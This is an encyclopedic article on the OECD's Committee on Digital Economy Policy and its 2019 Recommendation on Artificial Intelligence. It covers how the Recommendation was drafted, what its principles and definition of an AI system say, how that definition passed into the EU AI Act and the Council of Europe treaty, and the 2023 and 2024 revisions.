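# The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) and the 2019 AI Principles

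## How the committee and its expert group prepared the Recommendation, 2016 to 2019

The Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence is a short set of principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), now called the Digital Policy Committee (DPC), proposed it. The Recommendation has no legal force, but countries that sign it commit to doing their best to put it into practice. It is an open question how far such commitments change what governments and companies do.

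### The OECD and its legal instruments

*OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Kowalski and Mackenzie, 2024) describes the OECD as an international organisation in which 38 countries, most of them rich, co-operate on economic, social and environmental policy. A convention signed on 14 December 1960 established the organisation, which is based in Paris. Much of its work is gathering comparable statistics, studying national policies and writing standards.

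The OECD's governing body is the Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, according to the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for its AI experts. The Council meets once a year at the level of ministers. Delegates from national governments do the detailed work in committees below the Council, one for each field of policy. The Council creates these committees under Article 9 of the convention, and they can set up working parties and expert groups, according to the OECD's guide to its own bodies. The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, does research, organises meetings and helps with drafting. A new standard usually starts with staff and experts, goes to a committee for agreement and then goes to the Council, which alone can adopt it.

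Article 5 of the convention gives the Council a choice of instruments, including Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. A Recommendation is a political commitment, and each country is expected to do its best to follow it. A government that ignores one faces no penalty, although it may have to explain itself when the OECD reports on progress. Countries outside the OECD can also sign up, and any country committed to a Recommendation, member or not, is called an Adherent.

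### One committee, several names

The Council founded the committee on 1 April 1982 as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. It became the CDEP in 2014, according to the OECD's *In-depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), an internal review.

The latest change of name is harder to date. The OECD's terms of reference give only the year, 2024. An approval of December 2023 still uses the name CDEP, while an OECD paper (2024) records its approval by the Digital Policy Committee on 14 March 2024. The new name therefore came into use between January and mid-March 2024. The committee's *Participation Plan* (OECD, 2023) uses the new name even though the latest date in it is 30 May 2023, but staff probably changed the heading afterwards.

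Four advisory bodies represent outside interests in the committee's meetings: Business at OECD (BIAC) for companies, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) for organised labour, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC). The committee formally included the last two in 2008, which an OECD (2024) paper for the Council noted was early for an international organisation. According to the OECD's participation plan, some non-members also took part, including Brazil, Singapore and, until the Council suspended its participation in March 2022, Russia. In 2006 the Council invited China to become a regular participant, but China had still not accepted in 2023.

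### From a forum to an expert group

AI came to the committee's attention partly through the G7. Japan, which hosted the G7 in 2016, suggested that its members lead an international discussion of guidelines for AI research and development, according to IP-Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018). OECD staff later drew up a timeline of the organisation's AI work that starts with the G7 technology ministers' meeting in Japan in April 2016.

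The OECD held a Technology Foresight Forum on AI the same year, and a conference in Paris, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", on 26 and 27 October 2017. A month before the conference, G7 ministers meeting in Italy had declared a shared vision of "human-centric" AI, a term that also appears in the preamble of the Recommendation. Meanwhile, OECD staff were surveying the technology, its economic and social effects, and what governments and others were already doing about it. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), this work showed the need for a stable international policy environment.

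In May 2018 the CDEP agreed to form an expert group to scope principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI", with a view to a draft Recommendation in 2019. Before the experts met, the committee had thus already decided to seek a non-binding text, rather than a treaty, that would encourage both trust in AI and its use.

### Who sat in the expert group

The group was called AIGO (AI Group of experts at the OECD). National delegations and the four advisory bodies nominated most of its members, and it also included some invited experts. The OECD lists 55 participants, divided as follows.

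| Route into the group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National delegations (23 countries) | 31 | Fiona Alexander, US Department of Commerce; Edward Teather, UK Office for Artificial Intelligence |
| European Commission | 2 | Irina Orssich |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 | Carolyn Nguyen, Microsoft; Barry O'Brien, IBM |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 | Anna Byhovskaya, TUAC; Christina Colclough, UNI Global Union |
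| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 | Marc Rotenberg, Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 | Konstantinos Karachalios, IEEE |
| Invited experts | 13 | Jack Clark, OpenAI; Verity Harding, DeepMind; Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle, MIT |

Governments and the Commission chose 33 of the 55 members, though not all of their nominees were officials. Japan sent two university professors, and Slovenia sent Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher. Companies were represented beyond BIAC's four seats, since OpenAI, DeepMind and the Canadian firm Element AI joined by invitation. The list gives no employer for two of the business nominees. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft took part.

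Sixteen of the OECD's 36 members at the time, including Italy and Spain, had no national nominee in the expert group. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had nominees, although they were not OECD members.

Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the CDEP, which would receive the group's work. Little separated the independent experts from government delegates elsewhere in the group, too. Hungary's nominee came from its permanent delegation to the OECD, and one of Russia's was deputy head of the OECD unit in his ministry.

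Two subgroups worked on concepts. Grobelnik and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, co-moderated the one called "What is AI". Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA led the other, which dealt with the life cycle of an AI system, from planning to operation. The subgroups also drew on non-members, including Wael Diab, who chaired the AI committee of the standards body ISO.

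### Four meetings and a month of drafting

AIGO first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a trade union account of the meeting, described the expected scope as ranging from democratic and social values to operating requirements for AI systems and guidelines for public policy. The group met in Paris again in November. It then met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, alongside an AI policy congress, and held its last meeting in Dubai in February, during the World Government Summit.

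The experts could propose text but not adopt it. In its summary of *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the paper on their deliberations, the OECD highlights a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle. Both subjects appear in the definitions at the start of the Recommendation and are the clearest sign of the experts' influence on it.

The CDEP then turned the group's final document into a draft legal text and consulted other OECD bodies. At a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, about a month after the Dubai meeting, it approved the final draft and agreed to send it to the Council. That left little time for rewriting, so much of the experts' substance probably survived. The OECD's published account does not show which words the delegates changed, or how many.

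That account also mentions no dispute. The USCIB said delegates and stakeholders "uniformly lauded" the Recommendation at the CDEP's July 2019 meeting, but the USCIB is a business association whose members had helped to shape the text. Still, the participants wanted different things. In September 2018 TUAC had asked for a requirement that humans stay in command of AI, a right to explanation, money to help workers whose tasks change, and incentives for compulsory testing of AI by simulation. The unions got some of this. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"* welcomed the commitment to a fair transition for workers through social dialogue, and listed issues that needed more attention, such as the algorithms that set pay on online platforms and the data that employers collect on their staff.

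Rotenberg wanted firmer limits. While commending the US government for backing the OECD process, he had called in the New York Times for democratic countries to set "red lines" for certain uses of AI, according to EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse*. The Recommendation does not list any forbidden uses. Business was pleased for much the same reason, and the USCIB (2019) stressed that the principles "are not prescriptive". On hard limits, the text was closer to what business wanted, but the committee had already made that outcome more likely when it chose a Recommendation in May 2018.

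### Forty-two signatures

Ministers adopted the Recommendation at the Council's annual meeting in Paris on 22 May 2019. All 36 members signed. They can be worked out from the 38 members of 2024 in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea-OECD Digital Society Initiative* (2024) by leaving out Colombia and Costa Rica, which joined the organisation later:

- **Europe:** Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom
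- **The Americas:** Canada, Chile, Mexico and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea

Six other countries signed with them: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*, which draws on the OECD's announcement. TUAC's notice of the adoption names only the first four. None of the six had a national nominee in AIGO. The three non-members that did, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were not among the first signatories.

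The United States' signature drew the most comment. *America and its economic allies have announced five "democratic" principles for AI*, in MIT Technology Review, contrasted the Trump administration's eagerness for allies on AI with its readiness to build walls elsewhere, and the principles with China's use of face recognition and surveillance. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told an OECD audience in Paris the day before the adoption that his government had helped to draft the text. According to the White House version of his speech, he said that increasing research on difficult issues before proposing regulation was "foundational" to American policy. Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* quoted him in favour of "flexible, light touch policy environments". His remarks suggest that Washington could sign because it saw the principles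 as compatible with its existing domestic policy.

In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Alexander (2019), who had sat in the expert group, called the agreement the first significant step in a global approach to trustworthy AI. Fortune (2019) described the principles as "mostly fluffy stuff" and uncontroversial bureaucratic platitudes, but said the United States was undeniably better off joining such a framework than staying out.

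In its press release, the OECD had an answer to the charge of fluffiness. It argued that its non-binding principles in other fields had proved highly influential, and cited its 1980 Privacy Guidelines, which it said underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The precedent shows that a text without legal force can influence legislation. It is weaker evidence that the AI Principles would do so, because the OECD picked its own successes as examples and privacy law took decades to spread.

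### The G20 takes up the principles

On 9 June 2019, within three weeks of the Recommendation's adoption, ministers of the G20, the group of the largest advanced and emerging economies, adopted human-centred AI principles that drew on the OECD's text. This was the first sign of the text's influence beyond its signatories. The G20's leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month. Japan, which had pressed for AI guidelines in the G7 three years before, held the G20 presidency.

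China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa are G20 members that had not signed the Recommendation in May. By welcoming the G20 AI Principles, they endorsed a text derived from it. However, they did not become Adherents, and the OECD's arrangements for following up the Recommendation did not cover them.

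## What the 2019 Recommendation says

The Recommendation that the OECD Council adopted in May 2019 is short. It opens with a preamble and five definitions, followed by five principles for everyone involved with AI, five recommendations to governments, and some instructions to the CDEP. Nearly every provision uses the word "should". The OECD has since reworded parts of the text, including its most important definition, that of an AI system.

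### The definition of an AI system

The principles apply only to AI systems, so their scope depends on how the Recommendation defines that term. *The technical landscape*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, says that the expert group took its description of AI from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In that description, a system takes in information about its surroundings, works out what to do to achieve an objective, and acts. The Recommendation condenses this into two sentences with five elements.

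The Recommendation defines an AI system as "machine-based", but in the expert group's fuller account, both the sensors that gather information and the actuators that change something in the world may be human. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) uses credit scoring to show why this is awkward. On a strict reading, a program that only produces a score is not a complete AI system, because bank staff have to act on the score. If humans can be actuators, the staff become part of the system, which is not how most people would describe them. The Recommendation leaves out sensors and actuators, but it still does not specify where a system ends.

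The 2019 definition says an AI system works towards "human-defined objectives", such as judging whether someone is likely to repay a loan. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* questions how well this fits newer methods. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, people write general principles and AI models apply them when developing other models, so the human contribution is more abstract than an objective. The 2023 revision changed the phrase "human-defined objectives".

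The outputs are predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list omits text and images, which mattered much more by 2023 than it did in 2019. The outputs influence "real or virtual environments". A refused loan affects the real world, while AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program the OECD uses as an illustration, acts on a virtual board.

Finally, AI systems have "varying levels of autonomy". *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (Perset, 2022), a presentation by an OECD official, describes a loan system that can work with more or less involvement from human bankers. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a bank cannot escape the principles by having a clerk approve each decision. The definition also does not mention learning, and the OECD chapter includes models that experts write by hand.

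Two other terms determine who has to do what. The "AI system lifecycle" runs from design, data collection and model building through testing and deployment to operation and monitoring, often returning to earlier phases. "AI actors" are those who play an active role in the lifecycle, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. A bank that uses AI software it has bought is therefore an AI actor, as is the company that wrote the software. A loan applicant is only a "stakeholder", the wider term for anyone involved in AI or affected by it.

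### The five values-based principles

Under Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, all stakeholders should use AI to pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as greater creativity, less inequality and a protected natural environment. The principle has no qualifier, but it hardly needs one. It sets goals without requiring any particular act, so a breach would be hard to prove.

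Under Principle 1.2, on human-centred values and fairness, AI actors should uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law throughout the AI life cycle. The examples listed include privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. The principle states this duty without qualification, but the safeguards for meeting it are to suit the context and be "consistent with the state of art". The only example of a safeguard is a "capacity for human determination". This presumably means that a person can step in and decide, which is weaker than the human command over AI that TUAC had wanted. The Recommendation does not define fairness. *The Gender Code* (2025) describes the Recommendation as brief and general, with no focused attention to bias, although its principles are broad enough to cover gender harms by implication.

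Under principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, AI actors should provide "meaningful information", again subject to context and the state of the art. People should gain a general understanding of AI, know when they are dealing with it (including at work) and be able to understand outcomes that affect them. Anyone harmed by an outcome should get plain information on the factors and logic behind it so that they can challenge it, though the principle does not oblige anyone to hear the challenge. Providing this information need not mean publishing code. The OECD's *Public policy considerations* (2019), another chapter of the same book, notes that outsiders often learn little from code, that publishing it may reveal trade secrets, and that a ranked list of the main factors can be enough.

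Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, is the longest and comes closest to an engineering requirement. AI systems should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" throughout their life cycle, in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. A developer therefore cannot simply blame the customer for foreseeable misuse. The OECD's policy chapter gives the example of a sticker on a stop sign that could make a self-driving car read the sign as "yield". The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, but the text gives no threshold. It also does not specify who has to meet the standard, since the subject of the sentence is "AI systems".

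AI actors should also ensure traceability, which in practice means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions during the life cycle so that someone can later analyse an outcome or answer an inquiry about it. The duty is subject to context and the state of the art. Much else depends on these records. For example, a bank can hardly explain a refusal if nobody knows which data or model version produced it.

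The same principle includes risk management, which AI actors should apply systematically and continuously in each phase of the life cycle. The risks include privacy, digital security, safety and bias, so a principle with "safety" in its title also covers discrimination. How much an actor must do depends on its role, the context and its "ability to act". The OECD breaks the work into six steps:

1. Define the system's objectives.
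2. Identify the people involved or affected.
3. Assess the benefits and risks for them.
4. Choose ways to reduce the risks.
5. Put these into practice.
6. Monitor the results and adjust.

If each actor manages its own risks, it can miss harms that are only visible in total. The OECD chapter describes a hypothetical case in which many firms use the same few AI tools for loans, insurance and background checks, so a single error causes one setback after another. Each firm might rate its own risk as minor. The 2024 revision moved traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability.

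Principle 1.5, on accountability, was a single sentence in 2019. Under it, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, based on their roles, the context and the state of the art. It did not specify to whom they were accountable or what would happen if they failed.

### Vague by design

The phrase "consistent with the state of art" appears in four of the five principles. It ties the duty to what a developer can explain or trace, so the duty grows as methods improve. The duty also depends on context and the stakes involved, since a restaurant recommendation needs less oversight than a criminal sentence. But the AI actor is the first to judge its own duties, and its judgement may be final unless some other law applies.

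The law firm Allen & Overy remarked that the Recommendation lacked detailed practical guidance. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes the result inside companies, where units of the same firm may interpret fairness or transparency differently even under a common policy. The OECD explained in its background note that the standard had to be flexible enough to last in a rapidly evolving field. The Council also told the CDEP to develop practical guidance separately and report on progress by the end of 2019. This answers the complaint that the text was too short, but it does not help a firm determine whether it complies.

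Other sets of principles are equally general. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) groups the contents of AI ethics frameworks under eleven headings: privacy, transparency, dignity, trust, sustainability, solidarity, responsibility, justice and fairness, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and freedom and autonomy. Nearly all of them appear in the Recommendation by name or in substance, though solidarity is the hardest to find. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) also reports convergence among widely cited frameworks, and cites Mittelstadt's (2019) warning that principles can remain abstract or symbolic without enforcement. The wide agreement gives the OECD's five principles some legitimacy, but it is also to be expected when the wording is so general that few people could object to it.

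### An invented example: a bank buys a lending model

In an invented example, a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, connects it to its application form and chooses a score below which the system automatically refuses a loan. The bank's country has signed the Recommendation, and a financial regulator supervises the bank. The Recommendation does not mention regulators, but its Adherents have agreed to promote and implement the principles, and they can do so through a regulator. The table applies each principle to this example.

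| Principle | Developer | Bank | Regulator | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth and well-being | Design the model to serve people with little credit history | Use it to widen access to credit | Encourage such uses | How much profit to give up for wider access |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | Look for bias in the training data | Let staff overrule the score | Apply privacy and discrimination law to AI | Which measure of fairness to use |
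| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Give the bank the model's main factors and logic | Tell applicants about the system, and give plain reasons for refusals | Promote clear notices and reasons | Whether to accept a less accurate model that is easier to explain |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Test the model, and record its data and design | Log decisions, and watch for errors and bias | Ask for the records when problems arise | What level of risk is unreasonable |
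| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for the model | Answer for its use | Establish who was responsible | How to divide the blame |

Fairness is the hardest of these. If 100 men and 100 women apply for bank loans, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, a perfect model would approve those 140 people. It would make no mistakes about either group, but it would approve 80% of the men and 60% of the women. To make the same number of loans at equal approval rates, the bank would have to approve 70 men and 70 women. It would then refuse ten men who would have repaid and lend to ten women who would not. Both policies have some claim to be fair. The OECD accepts in its policy chapter that different notions of fairness cannot all be achieved at once, and the Recommendation does not choose between them.

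There are other conflicts. A model that isn't given an applicant's ethnicity may still infer it from their location, but the bank can detect this only by collecting data on ethnicity, which adds to the privacy risk. A complex model may predict defaults better but be harder to explain to rejected applicants.

The Recommendation gives no order of priority for such cases. It describes the principles as "complementary" and asks readers to consider them "as a whole". *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) offers a defence of this approach, arguing that people follow rules but weigh principles against each other. A fixed ranking might be a mistake, since privacy could matter most in one case and safety in another. The problem is that the bank does the weighing here, and it has a reason to refuse doubtful applicants because it loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one.

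Responsibility is also unclear. The model may have learned a bias from old data, but the bank set the cut-off and never tested the model on its own customers, so each company can point to the other's role. The Recommendation mentions models but does not define them, and it has no rule for dividing duties between the maker of a model and the operator of a system. Sun and colleagues describe a real dispute in which Clearview AI, a face recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database. They think open definitions suit a non-binding text but cause difficulty when lawmakers use them to assign obligations in binding laws.

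### No penalties

The Recommendation provides no sanction for a company that ignores its five principles. It "calls on" AI actors to implement them, but companies did not sign it. The main check on governments is an instruction to the CDEP to monitor implementation and report to the Council within five years and regularly after that.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), written around 2018, before the OECD adopted its principles, argues that human rights protection cannot depend on self-regulation or soft law (rules without legal force), chiefly because self-regulation does not bind anyone. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* adds that there is little evidence that ethics frameworks have changed how designers build AI. Both papers criticise such documents in general rather than the OECD's in particular.

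Defenders of soft law usually argue that it can shape binding law. Sun and colleagues trace most definitions of AI systems in regulations and standards, including the one in the European Union's binding AI Act, back to the OECD's work. Even the text on discrimination concedes that principles could inspire lawmakers. Project DisCo, a trade association's blog, argued in 2019 that principles one country pursues alone may have only local effects, whereas dozens of countries had signed the OECD's. According to the preamble, existing law on human rights, consumers and personal data is already relevant to AI, so the invented bank would probably not be free to do as it liked. But none of this means that the Recommendation itself protects a rejected applicant, and its value to her depends on what her government does.

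### The five recommendations to governments

The second half of the Recommendation is for governments, which should pay special attention to small and medium-sized companies throughout.

- **2.1, research and development:** Governments should consider long-term public investment in trustworthy AI and encourage private investment. The same goes for open datasets that are representative and respect privacy.
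- **2.2, a digital ecosystem:** They should foster the infrastructure and the sharing of knowledge that AI needs, and consider mechanisms such as data trusts for sharing data safely and fairly.
- **2.3, the policy environment:** They should ease the move from research to use, consider controlled settings for testing AI, and review their regulation.
- **2.4, skills and jobs:** They should equip people to use AI and take steps to ensure a fair transition for workers, through training, support for those who lose their jobs, and social dialogue.
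- **2.5, international co-operation:** They should work together on the principles, on global technical standards, and on comparable measures of AI and of progress in implementation.

Most of this concerns building and adopting AI. Even the review of regulation is stated to be for encouraging "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The provision neither requires new laws nor rules them out, so a government could cite it to support either a strict lending law or a test scheme with lighter rules.

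The Recommendation mentions developing countries only once, in the provision on co-operation. This fits how the text was developed, since no low-income country had a national nominee in the expert group. The OECD knew of the concern that a few companies and nations hold most AI skills, data and computing power. Its policy chapter mentions a Canadian research centre's proposal for a global fund to set up AI centres in low- and middle-income countries. The Recommendation contains no such fund and says governments should promote the sharing of AI knowledge only "as appropriate".

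Support for the Recommendation did spread. Malta and Ukraine soon joined the first six non-members, and by December 2023 the OECD counted eight non-member Adherents, including Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Singapore. But these countries signed a finished text, so stronger evidence that the content appeals beyond rich countries is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO, a United Nations agency with more than 190 member states, adopted in November 2021. It too is voluntary and promotes human rights, transparency, inclusiveness and international co-operation. By then, however, the OECD's principles had been public for two and a half years, so the two organisations did not reach the same ideas independently.

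## The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD Council has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it replaced the definition of an AI system and changed nothing else. On 3 May 2024 it revised many of the other provisions. The new definition has since appeared almost word for word in two binding texts, the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty.

### Why the definition came first

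The CDEP owed the Council a report on the whole Recommendation by May 2024, but it took up the definition earlier because chatbots and image generators had spread quickly since late 2022 and the 2019 list of outputs did not mention text or images. Lawmakers were also about to copy the old wording. In March 2023 the European Parliament agreed on a definition for the AI Act that was effectively the OECD's, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. If the OECD had waited until the Act passed, the EU might have been left with a definition that the OECD had dropped.

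Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD made the change in anticipation of its use in the Act. The OECD's background note is vaguer. It refers to a "window of opportunity" in 2023, though it gives alignment with "other international processes" as a reason for one of the edits.

The CDEP approved the draft on 16 October 2023, in a joint session with its Working Party on AI Governance, a permanent body of government delegates it had created in 2022. The Council adopted the draft about three weeks later. The committee approved an explanatory memorandum on 15 December, and the OECD (2024) published it on 5 March. The memorandum is not part of the Recommendation, but the definition is hard to apply without it.

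### The new wording

| 2019 | 2023 | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Cover systems whose goals nobody has written down |
| No equivalent | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Bring out the role of input, from people or machines |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Make clear that generative AI is included |
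| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Clarity, and alignment with other texts |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Reflect that some systems keep changing in use |

The OECD's *What is AI?*, an article that sets out the memorandum's main points, describes several kinds of objective. A developer may encode an objective directly, as in a game-playing program. Rules can also imply an objective. For example, a driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights but no stated aim of avoiding accidents, even though its designer had that aim in mind. A language model picks up objectives from the human writing it learns to imitate, and its engineers may not know what those objectives are. Some recommender systems only gradually learn what their users want.

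The OECD dropped "human-defined" from the definition, but according to the memorandum, a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development, even though some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. The OECD also states that humans are ultimately responsible for harm, and that the definition leaves liability rules to each country.

The definition distinguishes AI from other software mainly through the word "infers". The word usually refers to a finished system producing an output from an input, such as an answer from a prompt. The memorandum also applies it to the building phase, when a developer's software derives a model from data. A system can therefore qualify as AI because of how its developer built it, even if its later operation looks routine.

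Adding "content" clarified the definition more than it extended it, since one can describe a chatbot's text as a long series of predictions. The words "such as" may matter more in the long run because they turn a closed list of outputs into a set of examples, so a new kind of output will not require another revision.

The OECD's examples of adaptiveness are a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice and a music service that learns a listener's taste. Adaptiveness is a problem for regulators because they may learn little from a test at launch about a system that has changed since. They would need assurance about every future version, whatever data it processes, which is much harder to obtain. The OECD suggests running automated tests as the system adapts, so that one certified as fair does not become biased unnoticed.

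### A spreadsheet, a spam filter and a chatbot

Read literally, the 2019 definition could cover a spreadsheet in which bank staff have typed a rule to refuse any loan whose repayments exceed 40% of the applicant's income. The spreadsheet runs on a machine, serves a human-defined objective and makes a decision that affects someone. The 2023 wording arguably excludes it, because the staff supplied the whole method and left nothing for the spreadsheet to infer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret nearly identical wording in the AI Act, exclude standard spreadsheet software without AI functions.

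A spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled is an AI system under either definition, and the Commission uses it as an example. Its developer doesn't list the signs of spam because the filter learns them from the labels. If it keeps learning from messages users mark as junk, it is also adaptive. A filter that only blocks messages containing words on a fixed list is much closer to the spreadsheet.

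A chatbot built on a language model now fits the definition easily, because it has implicit objectives and generates content. A scripted chatbot that recognises "opening hours" and replies with a stored sentence probably falls outside the definition as the Commission reads it, although a customer might not notice the difference.

Systems that fall between fixed rules and learning are the hard ones to classify. The OECD counts systems that reason from knowledge written by human experts as AI, and the Commission includes early medical programs of this kind. They differ on simpler rules. The Commission excludes software that only carries out fixed rules written by people, but does not specify how much reasoning would make such software AI. The OECD counts the driving system with its rule about red lights as an AI system, so by its interpretation the bank's spreadsheet might be one too.

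The OECD and the European Commission read the same words very differently when they consider chess programs. The OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, as an AI system whose good moves came largely from reasoning about future positions. The Commission excludes from the definition a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules, which is broadly how Deep Blue worked.

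Statistical methods are similarly hard to classify. Logistic regression, which estimates a probability from weighted factors, can produce a credit score or filter spam. The guidelines include trained spam filters but exclude some systems based on regression, on the ground that these do not go beyond "basic data processing". They also exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. A bank could therefore struggle to tell whether its scoring model counts as an AI system.

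The OECD accepts that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software. It prefers a broad definition that includes simple systems and expects regulators to add criteria for particular uses. A broad definition works for a text without penalties, but it leaves those who write binding rules with the harder task of deciding which systems to cover.

### From the OECD into binding law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, by which time the EU was itself an Adherent. Article 3(1) of the Act repeats most of the OECD's 2023 definition, including the phrases on objectives, inference, content and physical environments. The main difference is in the treatment of autonomy. The OECD's definition covers it in a separate closing sentence, which since 2023 has stated only that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The Act instead defines an AI system as one "designed to operate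 with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 text that probably survived from earlier drafts of the Act.

The EU AI Act makes autonomy a condition, while the OECD definition only describes it. The Commission calls autonomy necessary and excludes systems designed to work only under full manual control. But the threshold is low, since a system qualifies even if a person enters the data, as long as it produces the output by itself. Almost anything that infers its outputs would pass, so the two definitions should rarely give different results on autonomy. Adaptiveness is optional under the Act, which says a system "may" have it.

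The wording of the definition matters much more in the EU than at the OECD. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that fines for prohibited uses of AI can reach 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, and that most of the Act does not apply to a tool that is not an AI system. It adds that the definition, after much lobbying, still leaves many questions unanswered. The Commission issued draft guidelines on 6 February 2025, days after the definition began to apply, and the final version on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the Act.

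The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD's text of 8 November 2023, citing the quality of the OECD's work and the benefit of common terms across countries. The wording differs slightly, in that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence environments. Countries can specify the definition further in their own law but cannot narrow its scope.

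The Council of Europe's drafters also drew on the OECD's latest work for their examples of activities in an AI system's life cycle. According to the legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, eleven Council of Europe member states had signed the treaty, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel. None had ratified it when the analysis was written, so it was not yet in force.

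The borrowing is unusually good evidence of the OECD's influence, since the Council of Europe names its source and the shared phrases are too specific to be a coincidence. The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its text with the EU's needs in view. These laws took a definition from the OECD, and that definition determines what they cover. The duties they impose also have other origins, and the definition did not require lawmakers to impose any.

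### What changed in May 2024

The second revision followed the five-year review. In its report to the Council, the OECD (2024) judged the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but proposed changes to nearly every provision. The ten principles stayed in the same order and still used the word "should".

Principle 1.4, on safety, gained a clause that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD's report links this to concern that humans might lose control of AI, which governments had discussed at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023. The definition of the life cycle now also includes retirement.

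The clause is the Recommendation's most direct response to that concern, but it does not specify who must provide the mechanisms or who decides that behaviour is undesired. A bank can switch off its own lending model, but the developer of a model that anyone can download cannot withdraw every copy, and "as appropriate" leaves unclear what the developer should do instead.

The 2019 text already required systems to be safe under foreseeable misuse. Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, now also asks for safeguards against intentional or unintentional misuse and use outside the intended purpose. The OECD reasoned that people can use adaptable systems for tasks their designers never planned, including cyberattacks, and that human error can also cause harm. The revised sentence in Principle 1.2 also replaces "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", which is closer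 to what the trade unions had sought in 2018.

**Information integrity.** AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. A separate clause calls for mechanisms to strengthen information integrity "where technically feasible". The text does not name any technique, such as watermarking. The OECD was concerned that realistic synthetic content could distort public debate and threaten democratic processes. Adherents who answered its questionnaire ranked disinformation among the main risks of advanced AI, though the OECD's chart of those risks is based on only seven responses.

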